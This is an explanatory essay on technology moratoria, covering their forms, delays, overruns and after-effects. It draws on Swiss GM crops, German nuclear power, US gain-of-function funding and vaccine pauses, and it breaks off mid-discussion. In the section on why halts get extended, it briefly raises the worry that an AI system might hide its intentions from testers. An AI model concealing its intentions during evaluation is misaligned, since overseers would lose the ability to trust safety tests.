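# The lasting social and institutional effects of technology moratoria

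## What is a moratorium on a technology, and what lasting effects might it have?

A moratorium on a technology is a halt to developing, studying or using it that its backers initially present as temporary. The word comes from Roman law, where it meant a deferment of payment that the emperor granted by edict. Lawyers and diplomats later extended it to the suspension of almost any activity, and since the middle of the twentieth century governments and scientists have placed moratoria on gene splicing, nuclear testing, commercial whaling and new territorial claims in Antarctica. *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) compares twelve such cases and places a moratorium midway between consent and prohibition, because when it ends the activity may resume in full, resume under new limits, or be permanently banned.

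Anyone designing a moratorium has to decide which activities stop, who declares the halt, and who must obey it. They also need to set a lifting condition for ending it, which can be a finding, a safeguard, a date, an event, or a vote, such as a majority at an annual meeting. People who call for moratoria are often careless about these details. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals to suspend climate engineering (deliberate large-scale changes to the climate), some of them so vague that readers could disagree about whether they called for a moratorium at all. Josh Horton, in SRM360's *SRM Bans and Moratoria*, points out that a lifting condition can be so demanding or ill-defined that nobody could meet it, which makes the moratorium a ban in practice. His example is germ-line gene therapy, which makes DNA changes that a patient's descendants would inherit.

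### Five forms

The mildest form of moratorium is voluntary restraint by scientists, who often have only persuasion to enforce it. In 1974 researchers agreed to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species, because they feared for public health and the environment. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, scientists judged the risks manageable and agreed to resume under strict guidelines.

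A funding pause directly affects only the work that the funder pays for. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that on 17 October 2014 the US government announced a halt to funding for new studies that aimed to give novel functions to influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The government funded most of the work in this field, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*.

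A suspension of use stops a technology's operation but does not restrict research. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government declared a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy and took the country's oldest reactors offline.

A legal ban with an expiry date usually has a sunset clause, a provision that ends the measure on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. The United States suspended deepwater oil drilling for six months in 2010 after a catastrophic spill. Some proposed moratoria also have fixed terms. In May 2025, three organisations called for a ten-year global halt to heritable human genome editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025).

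A de facto moratorium is a halt that officials impose without a law declaring it, by withholding approvals or funds or by writing prohibitive rules, so it is hard to date. Around the end of the 1990s, the European Community stopped approving genetically modified products. *European Communities* (Howse and Horn, 2009) describes a political decision by member states, never formally adopted, to give no more approvals until they had agreed on stricter regulation. The United States complained to the World Trade Organization and put the start in October 1998, according to a case summary on InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law. The WTO panel confirmed the moratorium in 2006 but dated it from June 1999 to August 2003, according to the US Trade Representative's case record, *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*.

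The forms overlap, of course. Germany's suspension of use had an expiry date too.

### Cost of delay, overrun and after-effects

Critics of moratoria say that they hold back benefits, last too long, and leave damage behind. These are separate complaints, but one episode in influenza research could be used to support all three.

In early 2012 virologists agreed to stop certain work on the H5N1 bird flu virus, after two laboratories had made strains that could pass through the air between ferrets. In letters to *Science* and *Nature*, quoted by the blog virology.ws, they promised a voluntary pause of 60 days. The research was still on hold when Science News (2012) looked back on the year. The immediate loss is the knowledge that the postponed experiments would have produced in those months. The months after the sixtieth day are overrun. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who led one of the two laboratories,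 wrote in an email published by KBIA (2014), a public radio station in Missouri, that new regulations and policies followed the moratorium. If the halt caused them, they are an after-effect, meaning a change in trust, skills, institutions or norms that remains once the halt has ended.

The benefits lost to a moratorium grow roughly in proportion to its length. If a technology would yield benefits worth *b* a year, a halt planned for *T* years that overruns by *D* years forgoes roughly *b* × (*T* + *D*). A moratorium's after-effects have no such simple relationship to its length. A pause that ends on schedule may still have permanently broken up a research team, while one that overruns by years may have almost no lasting effect. A halt that never ends has no after-effects in this sense, and its effects on society are those of a permanent ban.

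Some harms of a moratorium come from the delay itself, while others last after it ends. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) kept the two apart in their reasons against a moratorium on creating digital minds, which are computer systems capable of subjective experience. Those reasons included missed opportunities for gradual, low-stakes experimentation, the risk that a temporary halt would become permanent, and the risk of public distrust that would undermine later regulation. Other lists mix the two. The Congressional Research Service, writing about the 2014 funding pause, named late research results, scientists leaving the field and work moving to less restrictive countries as possible harms. Late results are an effect of the delay, but the departures would be lasting effects only if the people and the work failed to return, which nobody could have known at the time.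 The Service called the pause's impact unclear and probably narrow; letters had gone to at least 14 institutions working under 18 grants or contracts.

### The kinds of after-effect

A moratorium can have lasting effects, good or bad, on trust, skills, institutions, norms and respect for law.

Researchers who study trust usually distinguish between generalised trust, which is trust in strangers, and institutional trust, which is trust in bodies such as governments, regulators and scientific organisations. They usually measure generalised trust with surveys. A moratorium could raise institutional trust by letting people see somebody act on a danger. Horton thinks that halting large-scale geoengineering while permitting small experiments might reassure sceptical publics. The digital-minds experts worried that a moratorium could instead lower institutional trust.

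Skills are vulnerable during a moratorium because much laboratory and engineering work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and documents do not fully record. When a team disperses, its members take this knowledge with them. But researchers who spend the moratorium developing safer methods may return more capable.

Antarctica is the most favorable example of a moratorium's effects on institutions. By the 1940s, seven countries had claimed parts of the continent, and some claims overlapped. After 1958, they and other countries negotiated a treaty that left existing claims alone but barred new or larger ones. It also provided that no activity under the treaty could strengthen a claim, so nobody had a reason to build a base merely to support one. Herzog and Parson credit this moratorium with a central part in fifty years of scientific research and joint government on the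 continent. The moratorium is still in force, so these are effects of a continuing halt. A halt can also leave behind an office that produces paperwork but little safety. Kawaoka did not think the influenza rules had this problem. When the government paused his work again in 2014, he cited them in the email that KBIA published and wrote that he did not know what else was needed.

A norm that outlives a halt is welcome if the practice was dangerous but harmful if it turns out to be safe. A ban can also strengthen or weaken respect for law. People who see others obey a ban may come to expect compliance, while a ban that drives research underground, another fear of the digital-minds experts, gives people practice in evading the law.

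### Path dependence

A moratorium can continue to have effects after it ends. One mechanism is path dependence, the tendency of an early choice to persist because people build later arrangements on it. Puffert's *Path Dependence* explains this with railway track. The rails are 4 feet 8½ inches apart on more than half of the world's routes. The British engineer George Stephenson had worked with that width on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept using it, although engineers have usually favoured something wider. Trains that run at 300 kilometres an hour now use it. The width has outlasted all of the original equipment because new track and carriages have to fit those already in use, and a new line gains by matching its neighbours.

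A model by the economist Brian Arthur, which Puffert describes, can be adapted to show how a temporary halt might have a permanent result. Two rival techniques, A and B, each become more valuable as more people adopt them. A user who prefers A initially gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and each payoff rises by 1 for every ten earlier adopters of that technique. Suppose a government halts A, which is not part of Arthur's account, and 30 users adopt B in the meantime. When the halt ends, B is worth 11 to a user who prefers A, while A is still worth 10, so the user picks B. Everyone who comes later does the same, and A never recovers even though it is allowed again. The tipping point is a lead of 20 adopters. If the halt ends before B has that lead, users who prefer A still choose it, and either technique may win.

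The numbers are arbitrary, and economists disagree about how often such traps occur. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that people who can foresee a bad outcome and coordinate have a strong incentive to avoid it. For example, the supplier of a better technique can sell below cost at first and profit later. They argue that an inferior outcome lasts only where fixing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor for new and unproven products. The exchange suggests looking for lasting effects of moratoria where it would be expensive to rebuild what the halt dismantled, or where nobody noticed in time what was being lost.

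### Counterfactuals and natural experiments

The influenza rules came after the 2012 pause, but the pause may not have caused them. The ferret experiments had alarmed governments as well as virologists, and officials might have written the same rules even if no laboratory had stopped work. To find out, we would need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the pause. If *Y*₁ is the level of trust some years after a halt and *Y*₀ is what the level would have been without it, the after-effect on trust is *Y*₁ − *Y*₀, but no one can measure *Y*₀.

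Comparing conditions before and after a moratorium is a poor way to measure its effects, because moratoria tend to begin when other events could also explain any change. The 2014 funding pause followed a handful of safety lapses at federal laboratories. If confidence in virology had fallen over the next few years, the lapses alone might have explained it. The same problem affects claims that a halt did no harm. Jeffrey Heninger, in AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, observes that the American economy kept growing for 45 years while regulation made new nuclear plants uneconomical, but adds that growth was probably slower than it would otherwise have been.

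Researchers can estimate the effects of a moratorium using a natural experiment, a comparison in which events, not researchers, expose some groups and not others to a measure. The division of Germany after the Second World War is a well-known case because it put people with a broadly similar political culture under two very different governments. For a moratorium, suppose that one country halts a technology and its neighbour does not. Over ten years, the share of people who trust scientists falls from 60 to 50 per cent in the first country and from 58 to 52 per cent in the second. The estimated effect of the halt is the difference between the 10-point and 6-point declines, a loss of 4 percentage points. This estimate depends on the assumption that trust would have changed by the same amount in both countries without the halt. A worldwide halt would rule out this comparison because every country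 would be affected.

Choosing the cases is also difficult. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas argues that historians easily overlook technologies that governments considered and dropped, and that later observers misread the motives, assuming the technologies would never have worked anyway. For practical reasons, Herzog and Parson studied only moratoria that had attracted significant debate and an adequate literature, so their sample is likely to miss quiet halts, including any that had no lasting effects.

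### The dispute over a pause on AI

Much of the disagreement about after-effects now concerns advanced AI. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that maintaining an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state, and that the distrust and corruption it bred could persist after AI development resumed. Heninger replied for AI Impacts the same year that halts of single technologies lasting around fifty years have left the rest of society largely unchanged, and that a halt to AI could do the same. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the campaign for one, could backfire apart from delaying AI's benefits, though he allows that even a failed campaign might bring more money for safety research.

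## Do temporary bans end when they were meant to?

In his 2023 essay against an indefinite pause on AI, Matthew Barnett distinguished technology moratoria that ended quickly from those that became indefinite bans. His examples of short moratoria were the 1974 halt to recombinant DNA experiments, the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research and a partial American restriction on genetic screening from 2013. His examples of lasting ones included the 1958 halt to nuclear testing and various national moratoria on human cloning and germline editing.

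Barnett saw three routes to an indefinite halt. A government can write one into law, as many have done for human cloning. It can announce a short halt and then extend it; his example was Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. Or it can leave a technology legal but regulate it so strictly that hardly anybody can use it. He thought this was roughly the position of new nuclear plants in the United States, where capacity has been almost flat since 1990. He gave a 10 to 50 per cent chance that advanced AI will face legal restrictions that delay it by more than ten years and have no predictable expiry date.

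The division is useful but a little too simple, because the same halt can be classified differently in different years. The nuclear test moratorium collapsed in 1961, two years before the treaty that Barnett treats as its continuation, and the US government suspended gain-of-function funding again in 2025.

### Swiss crops

Switzerland has the clearest record of repeated extension. On 27 November 2005 Swiss voters approved a popular initiative, a constitutional amendment that citizens propose by petition, banning the commercial growing of genetically modified (GM) crops for five years. Times Higher Education (2005) put the majority at 55.6 per cent and noted that such initiatives, which must also carry more than half of the cantons, rarely pass. The ban was narrow and still does not cover field trials or the sale of GM food and animal feed, according to *Marketing of genetically modified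 organisms* by the SECB, the federal government's biosafety committee.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Gentechnikgesetzes* (2021), a dispatch to parliament, explains that research was exempted so that scientists could use the five years to study the risks and potential of GM crops in case the moratorium lapsed. The government commissioned a national research programme, but its final report was not due until mid-2012, and the moratorium was to expire in November 2010. In May 2008 the government therefore decided to ask for three more years. The Federal Council's *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”* says researchers should be able to finish without political pressure, and its *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) says the extension would gain time to develop scientific principles. Parliament approved the extension in March 2010.

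That first extension moved the ban from the constitution to an ordinary statute. The original ban had needed a majority of both voters and cantons. Since 2010, parliament has only had to pass an act to renew it, and that act goes to a popular vote if opponents collect enough signatures.

The research programme found no environmental risks specific to GM crops, as the Swiss federal government later acknowledged, but parliament extended the moratorium. The 2013 extension ran to November 2017. Its supporters now argued that the public disliked GM crops and that farmers could market the country's GM-free status as a mark of quality. Both had been reasons for the initiative from the start, and field trials could not have settled either argument.

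The government next tried to arrange an end to the moratorium by proposing special zones for GM crops and rules to keep them apart from other crops. In 2017 parliament firmly rejected this plan and extended the moratorium to the end of 2021. It also deleted the government's standing instruction to write the rules on coexistence. Farmers would need those rules before they could start growing GM crops, because Swiss law forbids any use of GM organisms that would harm GM-free production.

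By 2021 the argument had changed again because plant breeders had begun to use gene-editing tools such as CRISPR, which can alter a plant's DNA without adding genes from another species. The government told parliament that it lacked the data to assess the results and wanted to see what the European Union would do. In its consultation, 80 per cent of the 116 organisations and authorities that took a position supported another extension, including all 25 cantons that responded and most farming, retail and consumer groups. Business associations and the biosafety committee opposed it. The main scientific bodies declined to take a side, saying the decision did not rest on scientific criteria.

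Parliament extended the moratorium to the end of 2025, but this time it also told the government to draft a replacement by mid-2024, under which some gene-edited plants could be approved according to their risk. *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024), by the Swiss National Council's Committee for Science, Education and Culture, describes the delays that followed. In June 2023 the government said it would need until mid-2025, partly because it wanted to study a new European proposal. In September 2024 it decided to write a separate law and moved the date to early 2026. The committee then proposed extending the moratorium by two years, to the end of 2027, to give the new law time to pass.

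The Swiss parliament extended the moratorium on genetic engineering by five years, to 2030. The lower house approved the extension by 153 votes to 42 (Bluewin, *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*, 2025), and the upper house followed in June 2025 with no votes against (Wild beim Wild, *Extension of the Moratorium on Genetic Engineering*, 2025). This was the fifth extension. If the moratorium ends on time, it will have lasted 25 years rather than the original five.

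Pressure to end the Swiss moratorium is growing. The European Union completed its own, looser rules for gene-edited plants in June 2026, according to naturalsciences.ch. Buhl's *EU lockert Gentechnik-Regeln*, an analysis for the Swiss broadcaster SRF, notes that Switzerland's two big supermarket chains, Coop and Migros, now belong to an association that campaigns for such plants. But ending the moratorium may not bring them to Swiss fields. The industry association scienceindustries, which has an obvious interest in looser rules, complains in *Following the adoption of EU rules on new breeding methods* (2026) that the government's draft law is so demanding that nobody could use the new methods in practice. If it is right, Switzerland will have moved from repeated extension to prohibitive regulation, both routes that Barnett describes.

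Opponents of GM crops have also been preparing for the end of the moratorium. They petitioned for another constitutional amendment, which would require labels and a full risk assessment for every GM organism (Swissinfo, *Swiss anti-GMO initiative handed in at Bern*). The petition failed in June 2026 because officials found only 96,200 valid signatures, and the law requires 100,000 (SRF, *Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative*). The campaigners filed a criminal complaint, alleging that thousands of signatures had gone missing (Swissinfo, *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails*, 2026).

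### Germany's three months

Germany's nuclear moratorium can look like a short halt that became permanent. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel imposed a three-month suspension of a law that had extended the operating lives of the country's 17 reactors. The seven oldest went offline, and an eighth was already idle. During the suspension, reactor experts reported that German plants were fairly robust, while an ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close the eight idle reactors for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The last three ran until 15 April 2023 because of the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. No German reactor has produced commercial power since. In October 2025, demolition crews brought down the cooling towers at Gundremmingen,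 once one of the country's largest nuclear plants.

Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium was never extended. Parliament replaced it with a permanent phase-out law within weeks of its expiry. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had already legislated for a phase-out in 2002, and Merkel's government had postponed it only in the autumn of 2010. The moratorium suspended that postponement after a few months, and the country then returned to roughly its earlier plan. The postponement might have survived if not for Fukushima, but Germany might well have passed the same law even without the moratorium, since public opinion had turned and the Greens had won a historic state election in Baden-Württemberg in March 2011.

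Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, estimates that protest raised the probability of the phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. He spent only a few hours on each of his cases, so the figure is little more than an informed guess, but it suggests that the phase-out was partly due to protest, which began long before the moratorium.

German courts found that the state of Hesse acted unlawfully in 2011 when it hastily shut the two Biblis reactors without giving the operator a proper hearing. In 2021 the federal government agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation for the nuclear phase-out.

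### Nuclear plants in the American states

Several American states banned new nuclear plants without setting an end date. California's 1976 law allows no new plant until the state's energy commission finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for permanently disposing of high-level waste. The US Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, but the court accepted that California was protecting itself from the cost of plants that might have to close when their waste storage filled up.

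Other states adopted similar laws, and some have since removed them.

| State | Enacted | Main condition for a new plant | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1976 | Approved technology for permanent waste disposal | Still in force in 2025 |
| Montana | 1978 | Approval by the state's voters | Repealed in 2021 |
| Wisconsin | 1983 | A disposal site for waste, and a benefit to ratepayers | Repealed in 2016 |
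| Kentucky | 1984 | A means of permanent waste disposal | Condition relaxed in 2017 |
| Illinois | 1987 | Approved technology for permanent waste disposal | Lifted for small reactors in 2023 and for large ones in 2026 |
| West Virginia | 1996 | A working national disposal site | Repealed in 2022 |

The United States still has no permanent repository for waste from commercial reactors. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada in 1987, and the Obama administration abandoned the project in 2010. So none of the waste conditions was met, and these moratoria ended because legislators stopped insisting on those conditions. Kentucky's legislators replaced the requirement for permanent disposal with one for a federally approved storage plan, which a power company can produce.

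The halts that have ended lasted between 26 and 43 years. It is hard to know how much the moratoria mattered, because almost no one was trying to build a plant in those decades, even in states without one. High construction costs, cheap gas and federal regulation would probably have kept most of the sites empty anyway. That may also explain why the laws survived so long, since few companies had a reason to spend money fighting them.

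### Gain-of-function research

The American pause on funding gain-of-function research had no end date either, but it did have a condition that officials could meet. The White House announced in October 2014 that the pause would last until the government had assessed the risks and benefits of the research and adopted a new policy. It gave the job to an existing biosecurity advisory board, with help from the National Academies. A contractor produced a long quantitative analysis of the risks, and in May 2016 the board recommended extra review for a small subset of the experiments. The White House issued guidance in January 2017. On 19 December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a procedure under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals before funding, and the National Institutes of Health lifted the pause the same day, after three years and two months.

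More than seven years after the moratorium appeared to have ended properly, President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May 2025 that cut off federal money for dangerous gain-of-function research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. It also suspended such funding within the United States until a new policy was ready. The White House science office had 120 days to write one, but the deadline passed in early September 2025 without a new policy.

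The 2025 suspension, like the 2014 pause, was meant to last until the government wrote a policy, but the political circumstances had changed. The argument over whether the Covid-19 pandemic began in a laboratory had made the research notorious. The 2017 procedure had satisfied the officials who wrote it, but not the public or Congress.

### Thirteen moratoria compared

The table below lists these four cases and nine others. All thirteen are well documented, and most come up often when people argue about pausing a technology.

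| Moratorium | Stated term or lifting condition | Actual duration | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Until scientists had assessed the hazards or could contain them | 7 months | Scientists agreed on guidelines at Asilomar |
| Nuclear tests by the US, UK and USSR, 1958 | One year, renewable | Almost 3 years | The Soviet Union resumed testing |
| US federal funding of research on embryos from in vitro fertilisation, 1980 | Until an ethics board approved a project, though the board had ceased to exist | 13 years | Congress dropped the requirement in 1993, then banned funding of embryo research from 1996 |
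| New nuclear plants in Wisconsin, 1983 | Until a waste disposal site existed | About 33 years | Repeal, with the condition unmet |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Review of the catch limits by 1990 | 40 years so far | Still in force |
| Approval of GM products in the European Union, 1999 | Until member states agreed on stricter rules | About 5 years | Approvals resumed under new rules |
| GM crops in Switzerland, 2005 | 5 years | 21 years so far | Still in force, until the end of 2030 |
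| US deepwater drilling, 2010 | 6 months | Under 5 months | The government lifted it early, with new safety rules |
| Older nuclear reactors in Germany, 2011 | 3 months | 3 months | A permanent phase-out replaced it |
| Research on transmissible H5N1 flu, 2012 | 60 days | 1 year | Researchers ended it after several governments had reviewed their rules |
| Japan's active recommendation of HPV vaccination, suspended in 2013 | Until the government knew more about reported side effects | Almost 9 years | The government resumed the recommendation |
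| US funding of gain-of-function research, 2014 | Until the government had a new policy | 3 years 2 months | A new review procedure, then another suspension in 2025 |
| US regulatory review of germline-editing trials, 2015 | One budget year | Over a decade | Congress has kept renewing the ban |

Four of the thirteen moratoria met their stated term or condition, and the activity then resumed under new rules: those on recombinant DNA, European GM approvals, deepwater drilling and gain-of-function funding. This share is not a reliable estimate for moratoria in general, because the thirteen, like Herzog and Parson's cases, are halts that attracted attention, and there is no register of moratoria from which to draw a fair sample.

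It is also unclear what counts as one case. Switzerland could be one overrun or a run of six separate halts, and the American state laws could be one case or a dozen. Three of the thirteen are still running, so nobody can calculate an average duration. The table shows that long overruns happen in very different fields, but not how often they happen.

### Why halts get extended

Renewing an expiring moratorium is usually the easiest option, because a majority can agree on a later date even if it cannot agree on the rules that would replace the ban. The Swiss bill of 2024 changed only one date in one article, and the committee that wrote it held no consultation, on the grounds that everybody's position was known. The alternative was a new licensing system, which meant deciding which plants to cover, how to test and label them, and how to avoid trade barriers with the European Union.

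A moratorium is even easier to renew if it seems to cost nothing. The same committee told parliament that the moratorium had so far had no discernible effect on the Swiss economy. That may well be true, but economic statistics would not show what the country might have gained from crops that nobody has grown.

A halt can also create or protect groups that benefit from it. Swiss farmers market their produce as GM-free, and the United States and Canada have called the moratorium protectionist. The people who would gain from ending such a halt are often harder to organise, since they include customers for products that do not yet exist and firms that never started. Barnett expected that people who fear for their jobs, or who like things as they are, could keep an AI pause going long after its original backers were satisfied. The drilling moratorium, by contrast, left oil companies with idle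 rigs and Gulf coast communities losing wages every week, so both had reason to want it ended.

Some bans can be lifted only after a proof of safety that nobody can supply. Suppose that each use of a technology has an unknown probability *p* of causing serious harm, and that *n* independent trials cause none. The chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*. So 3,000 trials without serious harm allow an investigator to say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk is below 1 in 1,000, but no number of trials can show that it is zero. Evidence can meet the condition if the regulator instead asks for a risk below a stated level, such as 1 in 1,000.

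Barnett thinks that AI would make this worse, because the main fear is that a system might hide its intentions from the people testing it, so the trials would not be independent samples of how it behaves when it matters. He doubts that developers could prove a system safe within six months, or even within decades. He adds that a long pause would become more frightening to end. Computing power would keep accumulating, the expected jump in capabilities on resumption would grow, and governments that foresaw it might prefer to wait.

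In a footnote, Bostrom offers a psychological reason why a delay might be extended repeatedly. People often discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future, which economists call hyperbolic discounting. His example is a swimmer who has resolved to go in but balks at the cold water. Similarly, when the launch date for superintelligence arrives, the people in charge could decide "not today", then do the same on the next date.

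Suppose people value something *t* years away at 1/(1 + *t*) of its full value, and lifting a moratorium brings an immediate loss of 10 and a gain of 30 four years later. Ten years beforehand, they value the loss at 10/11, or about 0.9, and the gain at 30/15, or 2, so they schedule the lifting. On the day itself, the loss is 10 and the gain is 30/5, or 6, so they postpone it. With these numbers, they favour any lifting date more than a year away and reject any closer date. Under exponential discounting, which shrinks value by the same percentage each year, they would make the same choice however far away the date was.

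Bostrom notes that a delay can become endless even if everyone acts consistently. If influence always lies with people who are neither very old nor very ill, they may have good personal reasons to wait a few decades, and by then others with the same reasons will have replaced them. He expects competition to prevent this in most circumstances, but worries more about cases where a single developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

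Does this describe Switzerland? Only in part, I would have to say if pressed by the record of 2017.

The parliament that deleted the work on coexistence rules preferred a country without GM crops. Procrastinators normally make plans for the later date, but this parliament had none. The years after 2021 fit Bostrom's pattern better, because parliament ordered a replacement law, the deadline slipped twice, and parliament then voted for an extension three years longer than its own committee had proposed.

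### Do sunset clauses work?

With a sunset clause, supporters of a halt need a majority to keep it, rather than opponents needing a majority to repeal it. The legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued in *Temporary Legislation* (2007) that expiry dates suit newly recognised risks, because legislators have to vote again after they have learned more.

Most of the evidence comes from other fields of law, and it is mixed. After the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, the British parliament passed emergency powers against terrorism that needed renewal after six months. It kept renewing or re-enacting them until a permanent law replaced them in 2000. The US Congress put an expiry date of 2005 on sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. But some temporary laws do expire. The American ban on assault weapons ended in September 2004, ten years after Congress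 passed it, and the remaining temporary surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 when the two chambers could not agree on a renewal.

American states have set expiry dates for whole agencies. Colorado passed a law in 1976 that would close certain agencies unless legislators voted to keep them, and within about five years 36 states had similar laws. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey found that about a dozen had since repealed or suspended the process, which took up a lot of legislators' time. Reviews under these laws changed agencies more often than they closed them.

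We can't tell from these histories how long the same laws would have lasted without an expiry date. Legislators tend to attach sunset clauses to measures that are too controversial to pass otherwise, and controversial measures may be more likely to lapse anyway. In these cases, the laws expired when their supporters had lost their majority or had fallen out with each other. In Switzerland, the supporters included nearly all the parties, the farmers and the retailers, and opponents failed all five times the clause gave them a chance to end the ban.

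### What helped halts end

The halts that ended soonest had someone responsible for ending them. The recombinant DNA moratorium led to a conference with a set date and task, and the gain-of-function pause had an advisory board. Both groups had to answer a question about safeguards, which is easier than proving the research harmless. The American states had instead tied their moratoria to a waste repository that only the federal government could build. The Swiss had a research programme, but nobody had promised to act on its findings, and parliament did not act on them.

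Moratoria were also more likely to end when they were narrow and the people who lost out were organised. Virologists and oil companies could say exactly what they were losing. Outside competition can have a similar effect, and the new European rules may do more to end the Swiss moratorium than twenty years of research did. Bostrom similarly argues that a pause by a leading AI developer expires once a competitor catches up, whereas a tightly enforced worldwide ban would leave no competitor to create pressure to end it.

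He also expects a government moratorium to last longer if it grows out of a political movement that stigmatises the technology than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. The Swiss and gain-of-function cases fit this up to 2017. The American suspension of 2025 shows that a technology can still become a political target after a technical pause has ended in an orderly way.

A halt is easier to end if the means to resume the technology still exist. Swiss researchers could run field trials throughout the moratorium, so a later parliament can end it at moderate cost. Germany has been dismantling its reactors, so a government that wanted nuclear power back would have to pay to rebuild most of the capacity.

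## Does a pause lower public trust?

When regulators pause the use of a technology, people may conclude that it is dangerous and that whoever approved it made a mistake, which should lower trust. But a pause can also reassure people by showing that somebody is checking for problems and will act on them, which should raise trust.

The same person might refuse a vaccine after a pause and still think better of the agency that ordered it, so it matters what researchers measure. Some ask how risky people think a technology is, others ask whether people would use it, and fewer ask how much people trust the bodies in charge. Most of the good evidence concerns vaccines, because governments have suspended several while surveys or dose counts were already under way.

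### Experiments on precaution

Wiedemann and Schütz (2005), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk Perception*, set out the two predictions and tested them on fears about radiation from mobile phones and masts. They gave 246 people, mostly young, at the University of Innsbruck a short text stating that current exposure limits protect the public adequately. One group read nothing about extra precautions. The other three groups each also read about one measure: keeping exposure as low as possible, keeping masts away from schools and hospitals, or tightening the limits tenfold in some places, as Switzerland had done. Everyone then rated how threatened they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The three groups that read about a precaution felt more threatened than the first group, and it made little difference which precaution they had read about.

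In a second experiment, with 84 people, the precaution was to give residents a say in where masts go. People who read about it trusted public health protection less than people who did not. They also felt slightly more threatened, but that difference could be due to chance. In both experiments, some participants also read that scientists were unsure whether the limits were strict enough, and this had no effect on their answers. The official response seems to have alarmed people more than the scientific doubt did, though Wiedemann and Schütz acknowledge that their sentence about doubt may have been too weak to register and that the effects were small.

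Later results have mostly been weaker. *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty* (Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues, 2006) again found that precautions increased perceived risk, this time among 639 people at two Swiss universities. But *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings* (Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues, 2013) found a smaller effect among 3,902 students in nine countries, and only in some comparisons. It found no evidence that precautions reassured people. *Improving Precautionary Communication in the EMF Field?* (Boehmert, Wiedemann and Croft, 2016) did not reproduce the effect among 1,717 Australians recruited to match the population by age, gender and region.

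*Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?* (Eggeling-Böcker, Karabetsos and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2020 review which found that precautionary messages slightly increased the perceived risk of phones and masts, but that results for trust were inconsistent. In the paper's own experiment with 1,448 Germans and Greeks, only one measure of perceived risk rose, and only in Germany. The same team's latest experiment, reported in *RF‐EMF Risk Perception and Trust in Radiation Protection Authorities* (2026), found no loss of trust from simple precautionary advice among 2,169 participants.

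The newer experiments may have found less of an effect because their participants read a different kind of message. Many of the early texts described official measures such as stricter limits, while the recent ones advised people on how to use their own phones, for example with a headset. A moratorium is an official measure, so the early experiments are closer to it in this respect. They still differ greatly from a real halt, since participants lost access to nothing and answered straight after reading a paragraph.

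One explanation for the early results is that it sounds inconsistent to say the limits are safe but recommend extra precautions. In a focus group that Boehmert and colleagues describe, one participant suspected that officials knew more than they said. Explaining the reasoning does not reliably help. Boehmert's team added a passage saying that the advice was for people who wanted to reduce their exposure, and it made no difference. Eggeling-Böcker and colleagues added an explanation of how precaution against an unproven risk differs from prevention of a known one, and readers of the longer text perceived more risk than readers of the basic text.

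### The AstraZeneca pauses

In March 2021 many European countries briefly stopped using AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine because some recipients had developed blood clots. By 10 March, doctors had reported 30 cases among about 5 million recipients in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Denmark, Norway and Iceland suspended the vaccine on 11 March, and 17 EU countries had done so by 16 March. On 18 March the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed within days.

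*Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023) used an online survey of about 35,000 people across the EU in an event study, comparing answers in the weeks around the suspensions with answers just before them. On average, about a quarter of respondents said they were unlikely to take a Covid-19 vaccine. This share was 4 percentage points higher in the week after the suspensions than in the week before, and most of the increase then disappeared. The survey ended on 1 April, so it could not have picked up any doubts that returned later in the spring.

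The effect varied sharply with people's trust in science. Carrieri and colleagues compared the third of respondents in each country who trusted science most with everyone else. Hesitancy barely changed in the most trusting third. It rose by over 8 points more among the rest than in that group, mainly because more of them feared that the vaccine was unsafe.

An event study cannot show whether people were reacting to the pause or to the news about blood clots, because both came in the same few days. Researchers have tried to separate the two with difference-in-differences, the method in the earlier example of two neighbouring countries, only one of which halts a technology. They subtract the change in trust in the group without a pause from the change in the group with one. If trust would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the pause, this removes the effect of news that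 reached both groups, along with lasting differences between them, such as one being more sceptical to begin with.

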